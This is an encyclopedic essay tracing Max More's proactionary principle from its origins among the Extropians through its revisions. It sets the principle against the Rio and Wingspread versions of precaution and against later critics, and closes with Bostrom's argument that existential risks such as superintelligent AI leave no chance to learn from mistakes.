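# The proactionary principle and its uneasy fit with AI risk caution

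## The precautionary principle and the Extropians who opposed it

The proactionary principle is a rule for judging restrictions on new technology. The philosopher Max More wrote it in 2004 in response to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow a threat of harm to justify restriction before science has established cause and effect. He gave priority to the freedom to innovate. He argued that anyone who proposes a restriction should have to justify it and weigh what would be lost as fully as the harm it would prevent. More led the Extropians, a small movement within transhumanism. Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing.

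Some of the people who spoke alongside More in those years now want limits on artificial intelligence. In June 2001 his organisation, the Extropy Institute, held a conference in San Jose, California. According to the institute's *Conferences & Summits*, More gave the opening address and the artist Natasha Vita-More introduced a "Progress Action Coalition". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had recently co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, sat on a panel about "Ensuring Friendly Super-Intelligence" with the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg. The organisers called the conference part of a "cultural counter-offensive" against critics of technology. In January 2026 the same four people debated AI and disagreed about whether it should be restricted. Those who want restraint may have broken with the proactionary principle, may be applying it to an unusual case, or may have found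 a case it cannot handle.

In this dispute, superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. It is the extreme case of irreversible harm. The AI exception means favouring technological progress in general but wanting special restraint on advanced AI.

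### Rio and Wingspread

The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy. In the mid-1970s West Germany built its policy on a *Vorsorgeprinzip*, roughly a principle of foresight, which the English name translates. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives asbestos as an example. For a long time regulators had no proof that it caused lung disease, and when the proof came it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

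Governments agreed on the best-known version of the precautionary principle at Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) bars states from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation" where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage". A government can still decline to act because the damage would be slight or because the measure costs more than it is worth, and Principle 15 does not assign the burden of proof. Other principles in the declaration have a different emphasis, including a right to development and a call for an economic system that leads to growth.

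A group of 32 people went further in January 1998, when the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened them at Wingspread, a conference centre in Racine, Wisconsin. They included treaty negotiators, university scientists, a Greenpeace member, a trade unionist and a farmer. SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) contains their full statement. When an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", they wrote, people should take precautionary measures "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". They also wrote that the proponent of the activity, not the public, should bear the burden of proof.

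The Wingspread rule has a much lower threshold. For example, a new pesticide might give some farm workers a rash that clears up within a week. That harm is neither serious nor irreversible, so the Rio wording doesn't cover it, but the Wingspread rule does because it applies to threats of harm to human health. The Wingspread statement also has no counterpart to Rio's "cost-effective". The omission seems deliberate, since the participants complained that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt.

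The burden of proof probably makes the largest practical difference. Whoever has to make the case loses when the evidence is inconclusive. If ten years of studies haven't settled whether a chemical causes cancer, the factory can keep producing it where critics must prove it causes cancer, but has to stop where the manufacturer must prove it doesn't.

The weight of this burden depends on the standard of proof, which the Wingspread participants did not specify. The proponent is usually expected to show that an activity is safe up to some threshold, whereas opponents previously had to show harm up to some threshold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a common misreading that the proponent must prove safety with absolute certainty. One argument for placing the burden on the proponent is that it gives companies a reason to investigate their products, which they may prefer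 not to do if the products are presumed safe until somebody proves otherwise.

Scholars usually treat the Rio text as the model of weak precaution and the Wingspread text as the model of strong precaution. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) described a continuum between them, using four versions of the principle distinguished by the law professor Richard Stewart. Under the first and weakest, uncertainty does not rule out regulation. The second keeps an activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. The third requires the best available technology, and the fourth prohibits the activity, but both make an exception if the activity's supporters show that it presents no appreciable risk.

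Small changes in wording can move a text along this line. Sunstein quotes the Wingspread sentence twice in the same article, once with "fully" before "established" and once without. More's *The Proactionary Principle* also omits the word, and misdates the statement to 1999. When "fully" is included, the sentence most naturally covers hazards for which some evidence exists. Omitting it makes the sentence read more like permission to act on suspicion, which is easier to criticise.

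Sunstein regarded weak precaution as a truism, though a useful one against people who demand certainty before they will regulate. He attacked strong precaution, which he took to require regulating any scientifically plausible risk, however speculative the evidence and however costly the regulation. He argued that this rule gives no guidance, because both regulating and not regulating carry risks. A regulator who keeps a drug off the market protects some patients from its side effects but leaves others with the disease, so the rule forbids both blocking the drug and approving it. He thought the rule seems to give guidance only because people ignore some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than gains of the same size, so they notice the harm a technology might do and overlook the benefits they would lose by doing without it.

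A worked example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how two careful people can reach opposite decisions. A lake seems to be dying, and a regulator can add iron acetate or do nothing. Some scientists think only the additive will save the lake, others expect it to recover anyway, and still others expect it to die regardless. The lake's death counts as −12, and the additive's harm to land animals counts as −5.

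| | Additive saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under the maximin rule, the regulator picks the option with the best worst case. Here that is doing nothing, since −12 is better than −17. Under the minimax regret rule, the regulator picks the option that could fall short of the better choice by the least. Doing nothing could fall short by 7 (−12 against −5) and adding the chemical by at most 5, so the regulator adds it. Hansson considers maximin the properly precautionary rule. Minimax regret has the advantage of giving some weight to forgone benefits, which the Extropians thought regulators ignored.

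In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Noah Sachs (2011) answered Sunstein that shifting the burden of proof is a workable way to prevent harm, because it requires firms to research the risks of what they sell. That is a good reason to put the burden on a chemical manufacturer, but it does less to answer the complaint about opportunity costs, which fall on people who would have used the product.

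By 2002 campaigners were applying strong precaution to human biology as well as to chemicals. Sunstein quotes Brent Blackwelder, the president of Friends of the Earth, from his testimony on cloning to a Senate subcommittee. Blackwelder wanted decisions to prevent any activity that risks significant damage to others or to future generations, where the science is uncertain, "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur", a test few new medical techniques could pass at the start.

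### The Extropians and their mailing list

More moved from Oxford to Los Angeles in 1987 to write a doctorate in philosophy. The first issue of the journal *Extropy* appeared in 1988, and he later founded the Extropy Institute with Tom Bell. More used "extropy", a play on "entropy", to mean the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. Extropians were people who wanted to increase it.

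The Extropians' hopes went well beyond ordinary medicine. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) called for "an indefinite lifespan", biological and neurological augmentation, and expansion into space. He expected artificial intelligence, genetic engineering and molecular nanotechnology to speed up the transformation, and thought people would eventually merge with their intelligent machines. His politics were close to libertarian. He opposed "coercive central control" by experts and wanted many experiments to run side by side because, he argued, nobody understands a complex society well enough to plan it.

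In the same document, More wrote that Extropians favour "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies" but will not "stifle evolutionary advancement". Caution was therefore part of the creed from early on. Given what he wrote about central control, he seems to have meant caution by the people who build technologies, much more than caution imposed on them by a government.

Machine intelligence was on the programme from the first conference in 1994, when the roboticist Hans Moravec gave a keynote on "The Age of Robots". In 1997 a panel that included the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the economist Robin Hanson discussed whether AI would arrive gradually or suddenly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom spoke on a panel in 1999. For the 2001 conference, the Extropy Institute listed artificial intelligence first among technologies that "do have dangers as well as enormous potential for good".

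Between conferences, the argument continued on the institute's mailing list, which started in the 1990s and to which Yudkowsky, Sandberg, Hanson and Bostrom all contributed. Some of the earliest sustained arguments about superintelligence took place there, years before AI safety was a profession, alongside much discussion of other subjects. For example, *Papers at Transvision 2003 USA, June 27-29, Yale* (James Hughes, April 2003) announced the programme of a conference on transhumanism and bioethics, and the next message in the archive is about Iraq. Taking part in the list or the conferences did not commit anyone to More's politics, so former members who now favour regulation have not necessarily changed their views.

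### The Vital Progress Summit of 2004

The dispute that produced the proactionary principle was about medicine. An earlier U.S. federal commission had recommended a five-year moratorium on human reproductive cloning and no restrictions on cloning embryos for research. President George W. Bush then set up a new President's Council on Bioethics under Leon Kass, a physician and conservative thinker. The council called for a permanent ban on reproductive cloning and a moratorium on part of embryo research. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a transhumanist think tank, described the change as the revenge of the Christian right. This account is partisan, but it conveys the mood among transhumanists well enough.

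The council then turned from cloning to enhancement. In *Beyond Therapy*, a January discussion paper, Kass (2003) considered the use of biotechnology for "human improvement". The council published a report under the same main title that October. Kass's concerns went beyond safety. The announcement for a broadcast interview with him, Alliance for Aging Research's *Ageless Bodies and Happy Souls* (2004), raised a question that better safety data could not settle, whether slowing ageing would "alter the essential qualities of what it means to be human".

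The Extropy Institute responded with the Vital Progress Summit, an online debate chaired by Vita-More that ran from 15 to 29 February 2004. The day before it opened, Extropy Institute's *Artists for Smart Biotechnology! Press Release* (2004) promised a "ProActionary Statement" opposing both the *Beyond Therapy* report and the use of the precautionary principle to turn people against biotechnology. These targets differed more than the organisers suggested, since the precautionary principle deals with uncertain harm to health and the environment, whereas much of Kass's worry would remain if life extension were perfectly safe. The organisers linked them because either could keep a treatment from people who wanted it. In a second release, Extropy Institute (2004) quoted Vita-More as saying that no organisation or person should have "absolute power and authority" to hinder medical advances that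 help millions. Her argument rested on personal liberty and did not depend on weighing costs and benefits.

The institute announced thirteen keynote contributors. The largest group came from biology and medicine: the gerontologists Aubrey de Grey and Roy Walford, the molecular biologist Lee Silver, Gregory Stock of the UCLA School of Public Health, and Michael West, who ran the biotechnology company Advanced Cell Technology. Robert Freitas wrote about medical nanotechnology, and Christine Peterson headed the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology. The others were the journalist Ronald Bailey, the law professor Michael Shapiro, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, Minsky, More and Vita-More. More later credited ten of the contributors with keynotes and named Minsky, West and Silver as supporters. Yudkowsky, Sandberg and Bostrom were not among the thirteen.

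Kurzweil (2004), in *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, called technology "a double-edged sword" that lengthens lives and also introduces "new and salient dangers". But the summit considered stem cells, cloning and the treatment of ageing, where supporters could point to patients who were already ill and would die during a delay.

The institute had promised "a concise response to the current use of the Precautionary Principle". More wrote it, drawing on the keynotes and the discussion, and released a draft for public comment that made six objections to precaution. By mid-May it had reached the life-extension movement. Fight Aging!'s *The Proactionary Principle* said it had "a snappy name" and recommended it to readers as an answer to opponents of stem cell therapies, regenerative medicine and longer healthy lives.

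## Max More's proactionary principle and its revisions

### Six charges against precaution

More kept the six objections of his 2004 draft almost unchanged in version 1.2, which he dated 29 July 2005. In three of them, he accused supporters of precaution of looking at only one side. He argued that they imagine the worst a new technology could do but assume that nothing disastrous will follow from going without it. He said they also assume that regulation does no harm, although anything that holds back an economy tends to lower living standards and so worsen health. He also accused them of ignoring the benefits of technology and so, in effect, favouring nature over humanity. More cited the biochemist Bruce Ames, who had found that almost all human exposure to dangerous chemicals is to natural ones. More wrote that activists still worried mostly about synthetic chemicals, though a chemical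 has the same effects whatever its source.

More's argument about neglected risks is convincing, and Sunstein had made a similar point the year before More's draft. More's inference from living standards to health is less well supported. Richer countries are healthier, but that correlation does not show how many people fall ill because a government restricts one pesticide, and More gave no estimate.

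He also objected that precaution distracts people from established dangers. Governments have limited money and staff, so the more they devote to a hypothetical carcinogen, the less they have for infection or hunger.

The other two objections concern responsibility. More argued that the precautionary principle wrongly puts the burden of proof on innovators, who must prove their products safe after activists have already portrayed them as reckless, while the activists don't have to answer for the results of their own policies. His example was the Environmental Working Group, an American campaign group that opposed pesticides because traces of them might cause cancer. More complained that the group had apparently not considered that restricting pesticides would probably increase cancer rates, presumably because fruit and vegetables would cost more and people would eat fewer of them.

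Finally, he preferred the common law, which makes people liable for the injuries they cause, in proportion to how foreseeable the risk was. He compared precaution to a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops an activity before trial, except that no court is involved and nobody pays if the order was a mistake. Liability works well when a car's brakes fail and the driver sues the manufacturer, but much less well for a cancer that appears thirty years after exposure, when the victim may be unable to prove which company was responsible and the company may no longer exist. Precaution appeals largely because of hazards like this.

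More extended his critique further in *The Perils of Precaution* (More, 2010), a series of six blog posts in which he called the precautionary principle "ultra-conservative". His chapter in *The Transhumanist Reader*, an anthology edited by More and Vita-More (2013), made eight charges against the principle. The new ones included vagueness and a risk of corruption, since regulators who can demand as much testing as they like can also use that power selectively. He also applied the principle to itself, arguing that if it endangers people's health, anyone who accepts it should take precautions against using it.

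### The ten components

More's short statement of his own principle begins by calling the freedom to innovate "highly valuable, even critical, to humanity". He compared the full principle to a set of Russian dolls, with more detailed components inside the short statement. On 8 November 2005 More posted ten components to the Extropians' mailing list as an "almost-final" version, for a book that he was halfway through writing. He reworded them on his blog in *The Proactionary Principle (March 2008)* (2008), as follows:

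1. Guard the Freedom to Innovate. Because this freedom is valuable, the people who want to restrict a technology bear the burden of proof, and others should examine their proposals closely.
2. Use Best Objective Methods. Decision makers should follow an explicit procedure and disclose how they made their forecasts. More recommended disinterested experts, review panels and a devil's advocate, whose job is to argue against the favoured option.
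3. Be Comprehensive. They should compare all reasonable options, including doing nothing. They should estimate what people would lose by giving up the technology, and the costs and risks of whatever would replace it.
4. Embrace Input. They should consider the interests of everyone the decision might affect, and let those people or their legitimate representatives contribute.
5. Simplify. The method should be no more complex than necessary.
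6. Prioritize and Triage. More gave four rules for choosing among measures against side effects. Non-lethal threats to human health come before threats to the environment alone, within reasonable limits. Immediate threats come before remote ones, and proven threats before hypothetical ones. The last rule is to prefer the measure with the highest expected value, by giving priority to more certain threats, to irreversible or persistent impacts, and to proposals that people can carry out with the resources they have.
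7. Apply Measures Proportionally. Decision makers should consider a restriction only if the potential harm is both severe and significantly probable. If the technology also has benefits, they should discount the harm according to how feasible it is to adapt to it. Any restriction should be in proportion to the probable effects, and as narrow as possible while still being effective.
8. Respect Diversity in Values. People care about different things, so where feasible they should make their own informed trade-offs.
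9. Treat Symmetrically. A risk from technology should count the same as an equal risk from nature.
10. Revisit and Refresh. Decision makers should set a trigger for reconsidering the decision, late enough for conditions to have changed but early enough to correct a mistake affordably.

Much of this is ordinary good practice, and few supporters of precaution would object to consulting disinterested experts or setting a review date. The disputed parts are the burden of proof, the priority given to proven threats, and the conditions for restricting anything. Someone who wants a restriction has to show that the harm is both probable and severe, giving it less weight if people could adapt to it, and that the restriction goes no further than necessary.

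More (2006) described the principle as "neither inherently biased against innovation nor against caution". That is hard to reconcile with the first component, because More's rule favours innovation when the evidence is inconclusive, just as the Wingspread rule favours caution. He could defend this bias more easily than deny it, since he argued in the same article that people's survival depends on innovation because new threats constantly arise from nature and from other people. If he was right, some bias towards innovation is justified. Like the Wingspread participants, though, he did not specify a standard of proof. The burden is much lighter if critics only have to show that harm is more likely than not.

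### What changed between 2004 and 2013

The first version had seven factors. In July 2005, More announced nine components but listed ten. By November he had merged the rule about proven threats into the priority rules and added a component on trade-offs, so the total was still ten. In 2013 he reduced them to five "Pro-Actions".

| | 2004 draft | November 2005 | March 2008 | 2013 chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
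| Components | Seven factors | Ten | Ten, reworded | Five "Pro-Actions" |
| Burden of proof | On those who propose restrictions (factor 1) | Same (component 1) | Same (component 1) | Same (in the preamble) |
| Proven threats before hypothetical ones | A separate factor | One of the priority rules | One of the priority rules | One of the priority rules |
| Human and other intelligent life before other species | Yes | Yes | Dropped | Dropped |
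| Extent of restrictions | Proportionate | Proportionate | Proportionate and as narrow as possible | Proportionate and as narrow as possible |
| Review of decisions | None | Once conditions may have changed | Also in time for affordable correction | Continuous in some cases |
| Duty to compensate for harm | Not among the factors | Not among the components | Not among the components | Yes |

Every version includes the burden of proof, although in 2013 More moved it from the numbered components to the preamble. This hardly weakens it, because the preamble applies to all five Pro-Actions.

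The opening statement changed more than the table shows. In the 2004 draft, More set out what should happen "when restrictive measures are proposed", so the duties fell on people who wanted restrictions. From July 2005, he assigned responsibilities to anyone considering whether to "develop, deploy, or restrict" a technology, including innovators. The closing instruction also changed, from protecting people's freedom to innovate in 2004 to giving that freedom "a high priority" in 2005. More was turning a test for restrictions into a general method for making decisions.

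In 2008 More also offered slogans, the shortest of which was "Progress should not bow to fear, but should proceed with eyes wide open." He wrote that the exact wording mattered less than the ideas, but some of the changes matter in practice. The 2013 chapter in More and Vita-More's anthology makes the producer of a technology, or a user who is at fault, liable for harm and requires swift restitution. Earlier versions mentioned compensation only in the commentary. More had criticised activists for not answering for their mistakes, and the new rule applied the same standard to innovators.

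### Chlorinated water: an invented example

Chlorination comes first in More's list of advances that he thought the precautionary principle would have prevented. To use invented numbers, suppose a town of one million people has no water treatment, and waterborne infections kill 200 people a year. Chlorine would reduce this to 10. Some scientists suspect, with a probability of 20%, that the by-products of chlorination cause cancer, which would kill 30 people a year. Filtering the water better before adding chlorine would reduce those 30 possible deaths to 10 and cost the town $8 million a year.

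| Option | Deaths from infection per year | Expected deaths from cancer per year | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chlorine | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Chlorine | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Chlorine and better filtering | 10 | 2 | 12 |

Under strong precaution, campaigners only have to point to the possible cancer risk. The waterworks then has to show that chlorinated water is safe. It can't yet, so it has to postpone chlorination until further studies are done. If these take five years, the delay causes an expected 920 deaths (184 a year).

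Under More's procedure, the campaigners have to justify keeping chlorine out of the water, and the town compares all three options. A 20% chance of 30 deaths a year probably justifies considering a restriction. A ban fails the comparison because it would cause far more deaths than it prevents. Filtering passes the first test because it saves an expected four lives a year, at $2 million each. But More also wanted the highest payoff for the money, so if the town could save ten lives a year by spending the $8 million on ambulances, it should buy ambulances instead. Whatever it decides, it should set a date to review the cancer figures.

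Chlorination is an easy case for More. Even if the scientists' suspicion is correct, chlorine without better filtering leads to 40 deaths a year instead of 200. The maximin rule, which compares only the worst cases, therefore also favours chlorine. The town would have to ignore the infections to ban it. Some campaigners may reason this way, but careful supporters of precaution don't have to.

The two approaches give different results when the possible harm is unlikely but very large. Suppose the probability of a cancer link is only 1%, but the by-products would kill 15,000 people a year. The expected total with chlorine is 160 deaths, fewer than 200, so comparing expected deaths favours chlorine. Maximin forbids it, because the worst case is 15,010 deaths. Under More's rules the town might not consider a restriction, since he required a "significant probability" of harm and never said whether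 1% is significant.

### The conflict within the priority rules

More's rules for setting priorities can conflict, and he did not say how to resolve this. Suppose the same town can afford only one of two equally expensive repairs (again with invented numbers). Cracked pipes will certainly cause an outbreak of stomach illness this summer, which will cost the town $1 million, though everyone will recover. A leaking waste site has a 5% chance of permanently poisoning the town's groundwater in thirty years, which would cost $100 million. The town should repair the pipes if it gives priority to immediate, proven and more certain threats, but the waste site if it gives priority to irreversible ones.

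One way to resolve this is to treat the order of the rules as a ranking. In November 2005 More labelled them (a) to (e), with irreversible impacts last. Under that ranking, the pipes take priority, but so does any other immediate threat, however slight, over any distant catastrophe. More probably didn't mean this. He replaced the letters with bullet points in 2008 and put the rules into a single sentence in 2013.

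A reader of the economics website Econlib suggested another way in 2007. A post there had praised More's "deep appreciation for the great economic concept of opportunity cost" and quoted the priority rules with approval. The reader commented that More should add "ceteris paribus" (other things being equal) to each rule, because otherwise the wording could be "dangerously misleading". An irreversible threat would then take priority over a temporary one that is equally likely and equally near. That seems sensible, but the town's two threats differ in all these respects, so the rules no longer give an answer.

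The town could also follow More's instruction to prefer the highest expected value. The expected loss is $5 million from the waste site and $1 million from the pipes, so the town should deal with the waste site first. This calculation already includes the probability of each threat, so giving extra priority to the more certain one would count probability twice. The answer also depends on how much the town discounts future losses, and More did not recommend a rate. At 6% a year, the expected loss from the waste site falls to about $0.9 million, and the pipes again take priority.

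In his and Vita-More's anthology, More criticised the precautionary principle for failing to explain what "irreversible" means. He pointed out that a claim of irreversible harm may be false, and that an irreversible change may be unimportant. Both points are fair, but his own rules give priority to irreversible impacts without defining them either. This omission matters most for existential risks, which can be remote, hypothetical and irreversible all together.

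### Learning by acting

More's main argument for trying new technologies is that people learn from the results. He called this "learning by acting" and thought it should accompany planning. When a government halts a technology, people lose the chance to run different experiments and find out what works. He wanted to let "a thousand flowers bloom" and remove the weeds afterwards. In 2013 he quoted Ingo Potrykus, the plant scientist who invented Golden Rice, a genetically modified crop. Potrykus called applying the precautionary principle to science "basically anti-science", since scientists explore the unknown and can't predict what they will find.

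The technology writer Kevin Kelly explained in more detail why tests before release are not enough. In The Technium's *The Pro-Actionary Principle*, he distinguished a technology's direct effects from its second-order effects, which appear only when many people use it. Early motorists worried that the engine might explode or the brakes might fail, and an engineer could test for both. The larger problems came from millions of cars together, and no trial of a few cars would have revealed them: pollution, road deaths, suburbs and long commutes. Kelly concluded that people should try out a new idea at once and keep testing it for as long as they use it.

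This works only if people can repair their mistakes. They have to notice the harm in time, trace it to its cause, and be able to stop. The town's chlorine shows how this can fail. Suppose the by-products do cause 30 deaths for each year of exposure, but the cancers take twenty years to develop. By the time the first people die, the town has been drinking the water for twenty years. Even if it stops using chlorine that day, about 600 people will die because of what they have already drunk, though this town and others can learn from the mistake.

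More's seventh component provides some protection against harms that nobody can adapt to. Decision makers discount a harm according to how feasible it is to adapt to it, so these harms should count in full. They must still be significantly probable, however, and the evidence for that may not exist until people have used the technology for years. The other safeguard, correcting mistakes, would not work after extinction because nobody would survive to make the correction, as Bostrom had argued in 2002. More's 2013 chapter mentions extinction risks, including one from superintelligent AI, and recommends discussing them without becoming "obsessive". He wrote that if some groups try to build dangerous viruses, others had better develop faster ways of identifying and defeating them.

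Kelly's example also supports a worry about his own advice. If the serious problems with cars appear only when almost everyone drives, people discover them after building suburbs and jobs around driving, when it is very hard to go back.

### Two alternatives, from Cascio and Kelly

In March 2006 the futurist Jamais Cascio proposed a "reversibility principle" as an alternative to both precaution and proaction. George Dvorsky, a transhumanist blogger, quoted it at length in *Cascio's Reversibility Principle* (2006). When a beneficial technology might have serious negative results, Cascio wanted decisions to have "a strong bias towards the ability to step back and reverse the decision". He also wanted people to consider what benefits they would lose without the technology, how others might misuse it, and how it would interact with existing systems. For example, he thought scientists should design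 genetically modified crops so that people could remove them from the environment if problems emerged.

Cascio agreed with More about lost benefits and about revisiting decisions, but he made reversibility the main consideration, while More lists it as one of several. For example, the town might compare chlorine with a modified microbe that cleans the water but spreads into nearby rivers. The waterworks can turn off the chlorine in an afternoon, but may never be able to recover the microbe. If both would save the same number of lives, Cascio's rule clearly favours chlorine. Under More's rules, the town would also consider reversibility, but would weigh it against how certain and how immediate the harm is. The Kurzweil Library's *Dangerous Knowledge* (2006) quoted Cascio's reason, that people find better solutions when they have more options left.

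Cascio doubted whether reversing a decision is possible at all, and whether anyone can predict the outcomes well enough to know. He therefore offered the principle as a guide to thinking and accepted that the most reversible choice would sometimes be wrong. A preference for reversibility doesn't always favour waiting, because the effects of delay can also be irreversible, as when a patient dies while a regulator waits for more evidence about a treatment.

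Dvorsky thought the idea might work for biotechnology and the environment but doubted that people would reverse course in practice. He expected companies to continue with anything profitable and black markets to supply whatever governments banned. He also claimed that armed forces never give up a weapon once they have it. That was too strong, since South Africa had dismantled its nuclear weapons by the early 1990s, but he was right that a technology may be physically easy to withdraw and still hard to give up because powerful people want to keep it.

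Kelly reduced the ten components of More's principle to five "Pro-Actions": anticipate the effects, assess them continuously, rank the risks (including natural ones), compensate people quickly for harm, and redirect a technology instead of prohibiting it. He left out the freedom to innovate and the burden of proof. More defended innovation partly as a liberty, but Kelly relied on claims about what works. He reviewed past bans and concluded that most had only displaced the technology for a time. Bans on genetically modified food, for example, had moved the crops to other continents.

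Redirection may require more restriction than Kelly's wording suggests. He wanted people to stop spraying the insecticide DDT on crops and use it in homes against malaria. Farmers who profit from spraying will probably continue unless someone forbids it, so his proposal amounts to banning one use and allowing another. This is close to what More meant by a narrow restriction.

More seems to have learned from Kelly in turn. More's 2013 chapter also has five "Pro-Actions", a rule on quick restitution, and a suggestion that people treat daily use of a technology as a large experiment. The Technium refers only to More's 2004 and 2005 versions, so Kelly probably wrote first. Unlike Kelly, More kept the burden of proof.

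### The charge that More attacks only strong precaution

Holbrook and Briggle, two philosophers at the University of North Texas, made the main academic comparison of the precautionary and proactionary principles in *Knowing and acting* (2013). They argued that the principles lie on a continuum and differ over how much people should know before they act. They wrote that More could present them as opposites only because he described precaution in extreme terms, and that his own principle would be just as easy to caricature as permission to ignore every risk. Nobody seriously wants to release completely unknown chemicals everywhere or shut down all industry.

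The 2005 text largely supports this criticism. More distinguished weak from strong precaution and quoted the Rio declaration, including its reference to "cost-effective measures". He then called all versions inadequate, but his objections mostly fit the strong one. His complaints about the burden of proof and about ignoring the costs of regulation, for example, don't apply to the Rio text. He also quoted, without naming a source, an "alternative formulation" that would permit no new technology without scientific proof that it is harmless.

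Official practice was also more moderate than he suggested. As Holbrook and Briggle explain, the European Commission decided in 2000 that precautionary measures should be proportionate and consistent, take account of costs and benefits, and change in light of new scientific evidence. More asks for most of this himself. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, recommends that governments consider how and under what conditions people should use a technology, not only whether to allow it. More had written in 2006 that the question was "not only whether you go or not go, but which way should we go?" In 2013 he added that people need not wait for full scientific certainty before protecting health or the environment, which is very close to what governments had agreed at Rio.

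More answered the charge of caricature in 2013 by arguing that the precautionary principle would stop all progress if taken literally, and can't guide decisions if it isn't. People then apply it selectively, he said, which gives officials arbitrary power. Stirling (2016), a defender of precaution, thought that much of the criticism had more to do with power in the regulatory process than with precaution itself. More's argument also counts against his own principle, because he left "significant probability" and "reasonable limits" undefined, so officials could apply his rules selectively too.

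*The Precautionary Principle* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) states a strong form of precaution precisely and reserves it for a limited set of contexts. It argues for severe limits on genetically modified organisms on the grounds that they risk global harm, but describes the potential harm from nuclear energy as comparatively limited and better understood. This version would not have stopped X-rays or electricity, so More's claim that precaution would have halted progress doesn't refute it. He would still have disagreed about modified crops, which he expected to help feed billions of people.

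Holbrook and Briggle doubted that either principle could settle a dispute by itself. They used fracking as an example. Engineers first tried it on a gas well in Kansas in 1947, with disappointing results. In 1949 they treated 332 wells and increased average production by 75%. The early trials gave them some reason to expect more gas, but did not show what the chemicals might do to groundwater. An environmentalist today fears pollution most and an investor fears a poor return, so both can call their position precautionary. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, favours precaution about fracking and innovation in solar power. People may therefore choose whichever principle supports a decision they have already made. Holbrook and Briggle thought the principles could still help bring such disagreements into the open.

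They also recommended replacing arguments about the burden of proof with a discussion of the "burden of risk". For each technology, people on both sides would decide who should pay for research, who should bear which possible harms, and who should repair the damage. This improves on More's earlier versions, in which he gave little attention to the possibility that a company profits while its neighbours bear the risk. The liability rule in his 2013 chapter deals with part of the problem.

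The burden of proof still matters, however, because the evidence may be inconclusive even after the research and the discussion. In that case, the Wingspread rule requires the company to wait, while every version of More's principle allows it to drill.

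## Bostrom's argument that extinction cannot be learned from

Learning by acting works only if someone survives to learn. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom made this point before More wrote his principle. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) argued that people need a different approach to any technology that could destroy humanity at the first mistake. He had presented an earlier version at a Foresight Institute gathering in April 2001.

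Bostrom was part of the movement he was warning. In February 1998 he used the Extropians' mailing list to announce the World Transhumanist Association, which he founded with the British philosopher David Pearce. In its mission statement, posted in *Announcement* (1998), he promised to make the public aware of "the benefits, but also the risks" of technologies for overcoming biological limits. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), he wrote that the association was open to transhumanists of every political view and aimed at academic respectability. Max More contributed to its founding documents, so the association and the Extropians overlapped.

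The computer scientist Bill Joy had already called on people in 2000 to give up developing AI, nanotechnology and genetics. His critics replied that a ban was unrealistic, would deprive people of great benefits, and might increase the risk by driving research underground or into less cautious countries. Bostrom shared much of Joy's fear and many of the critics' doubts.

### Risks that leave no survivors

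Bostrom classified risks by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. His grid has six cells, and only the cell for global risks that allow no recovery counts as existential.

| | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

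A nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not be an existential risk in this scheme, although it could be terminal for the cities attacked. *Calamity Theory*, in its chapter *Endgame Philosophy*, criticises the definition as too narrow and for putting survivable mass suffering in a lesser class. Bostrom, however, wrote that "endurable" doesn't mean acceptable. His distinction is the right one for deciding whether people can learn from a disaster, even though it is a poor guide to how much the disaster matters.

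People have learned to live with earthquakes, poisonous foods and car accidents because these have happened many times and left survivors. Bostrom called this the reactive approach, in which people see what happens, limit the damage and learn from experience. He thought it unworkable for existential risks, where "there is no opportunity to learn from errors", and wrote that "we must take a proactive approach" instead.

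Bostrom's word "proactive" is close to More's "proactionary", but he meant something different by it. He wanted people to foresee new threats, take decisive action before any harm occurred, and accept the moral and economic costs. More also asked for forecasts, but he relied much more on learning by acting.

More's preferred remedy, liability, also fails here, since after an extinction no one is left to sue or to pay damages. Markets also tend to provide too little protection against existential risk, which Bostrom described as a global public good. Everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay, so private buyers tend to purchase too little. He concluded that governments may have to act together and that national sovereignty is no excuse for refusing.

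Bostrom imagined a laboratory that has just built a machine able to assemble almost anything atom by atom. Other laboratories will soon have one too, and a malicious owner could use it to make self-replicating robots that destroy the biosphere. Bostrom wanted temporary limits on the use of such machines, with thorough monitoring, until defences exist. Countries that refused to join would face persuasion and then, if everything else failed, force. He wrote that the force should be no greater than necessary and that the attackers might owe the country's people compensation. More's rule that restrictions should be proportionate looks very similar, but More did not propose enforcing it by military force.

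Bostrom still did not adopt a strong version of the precautionary principle. In a note, he took its core to be that people must act on their best current estimate of a risk, even if the risk later proves imaginary. Before the first atomic test, for example, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but while nobody could be sure of that, the test carried an existential risk in the sense that matters for decisions. Bostrom thought stronger versions of the principle, such as those about the burden of proof, could easily become "unreasonably simplistic".

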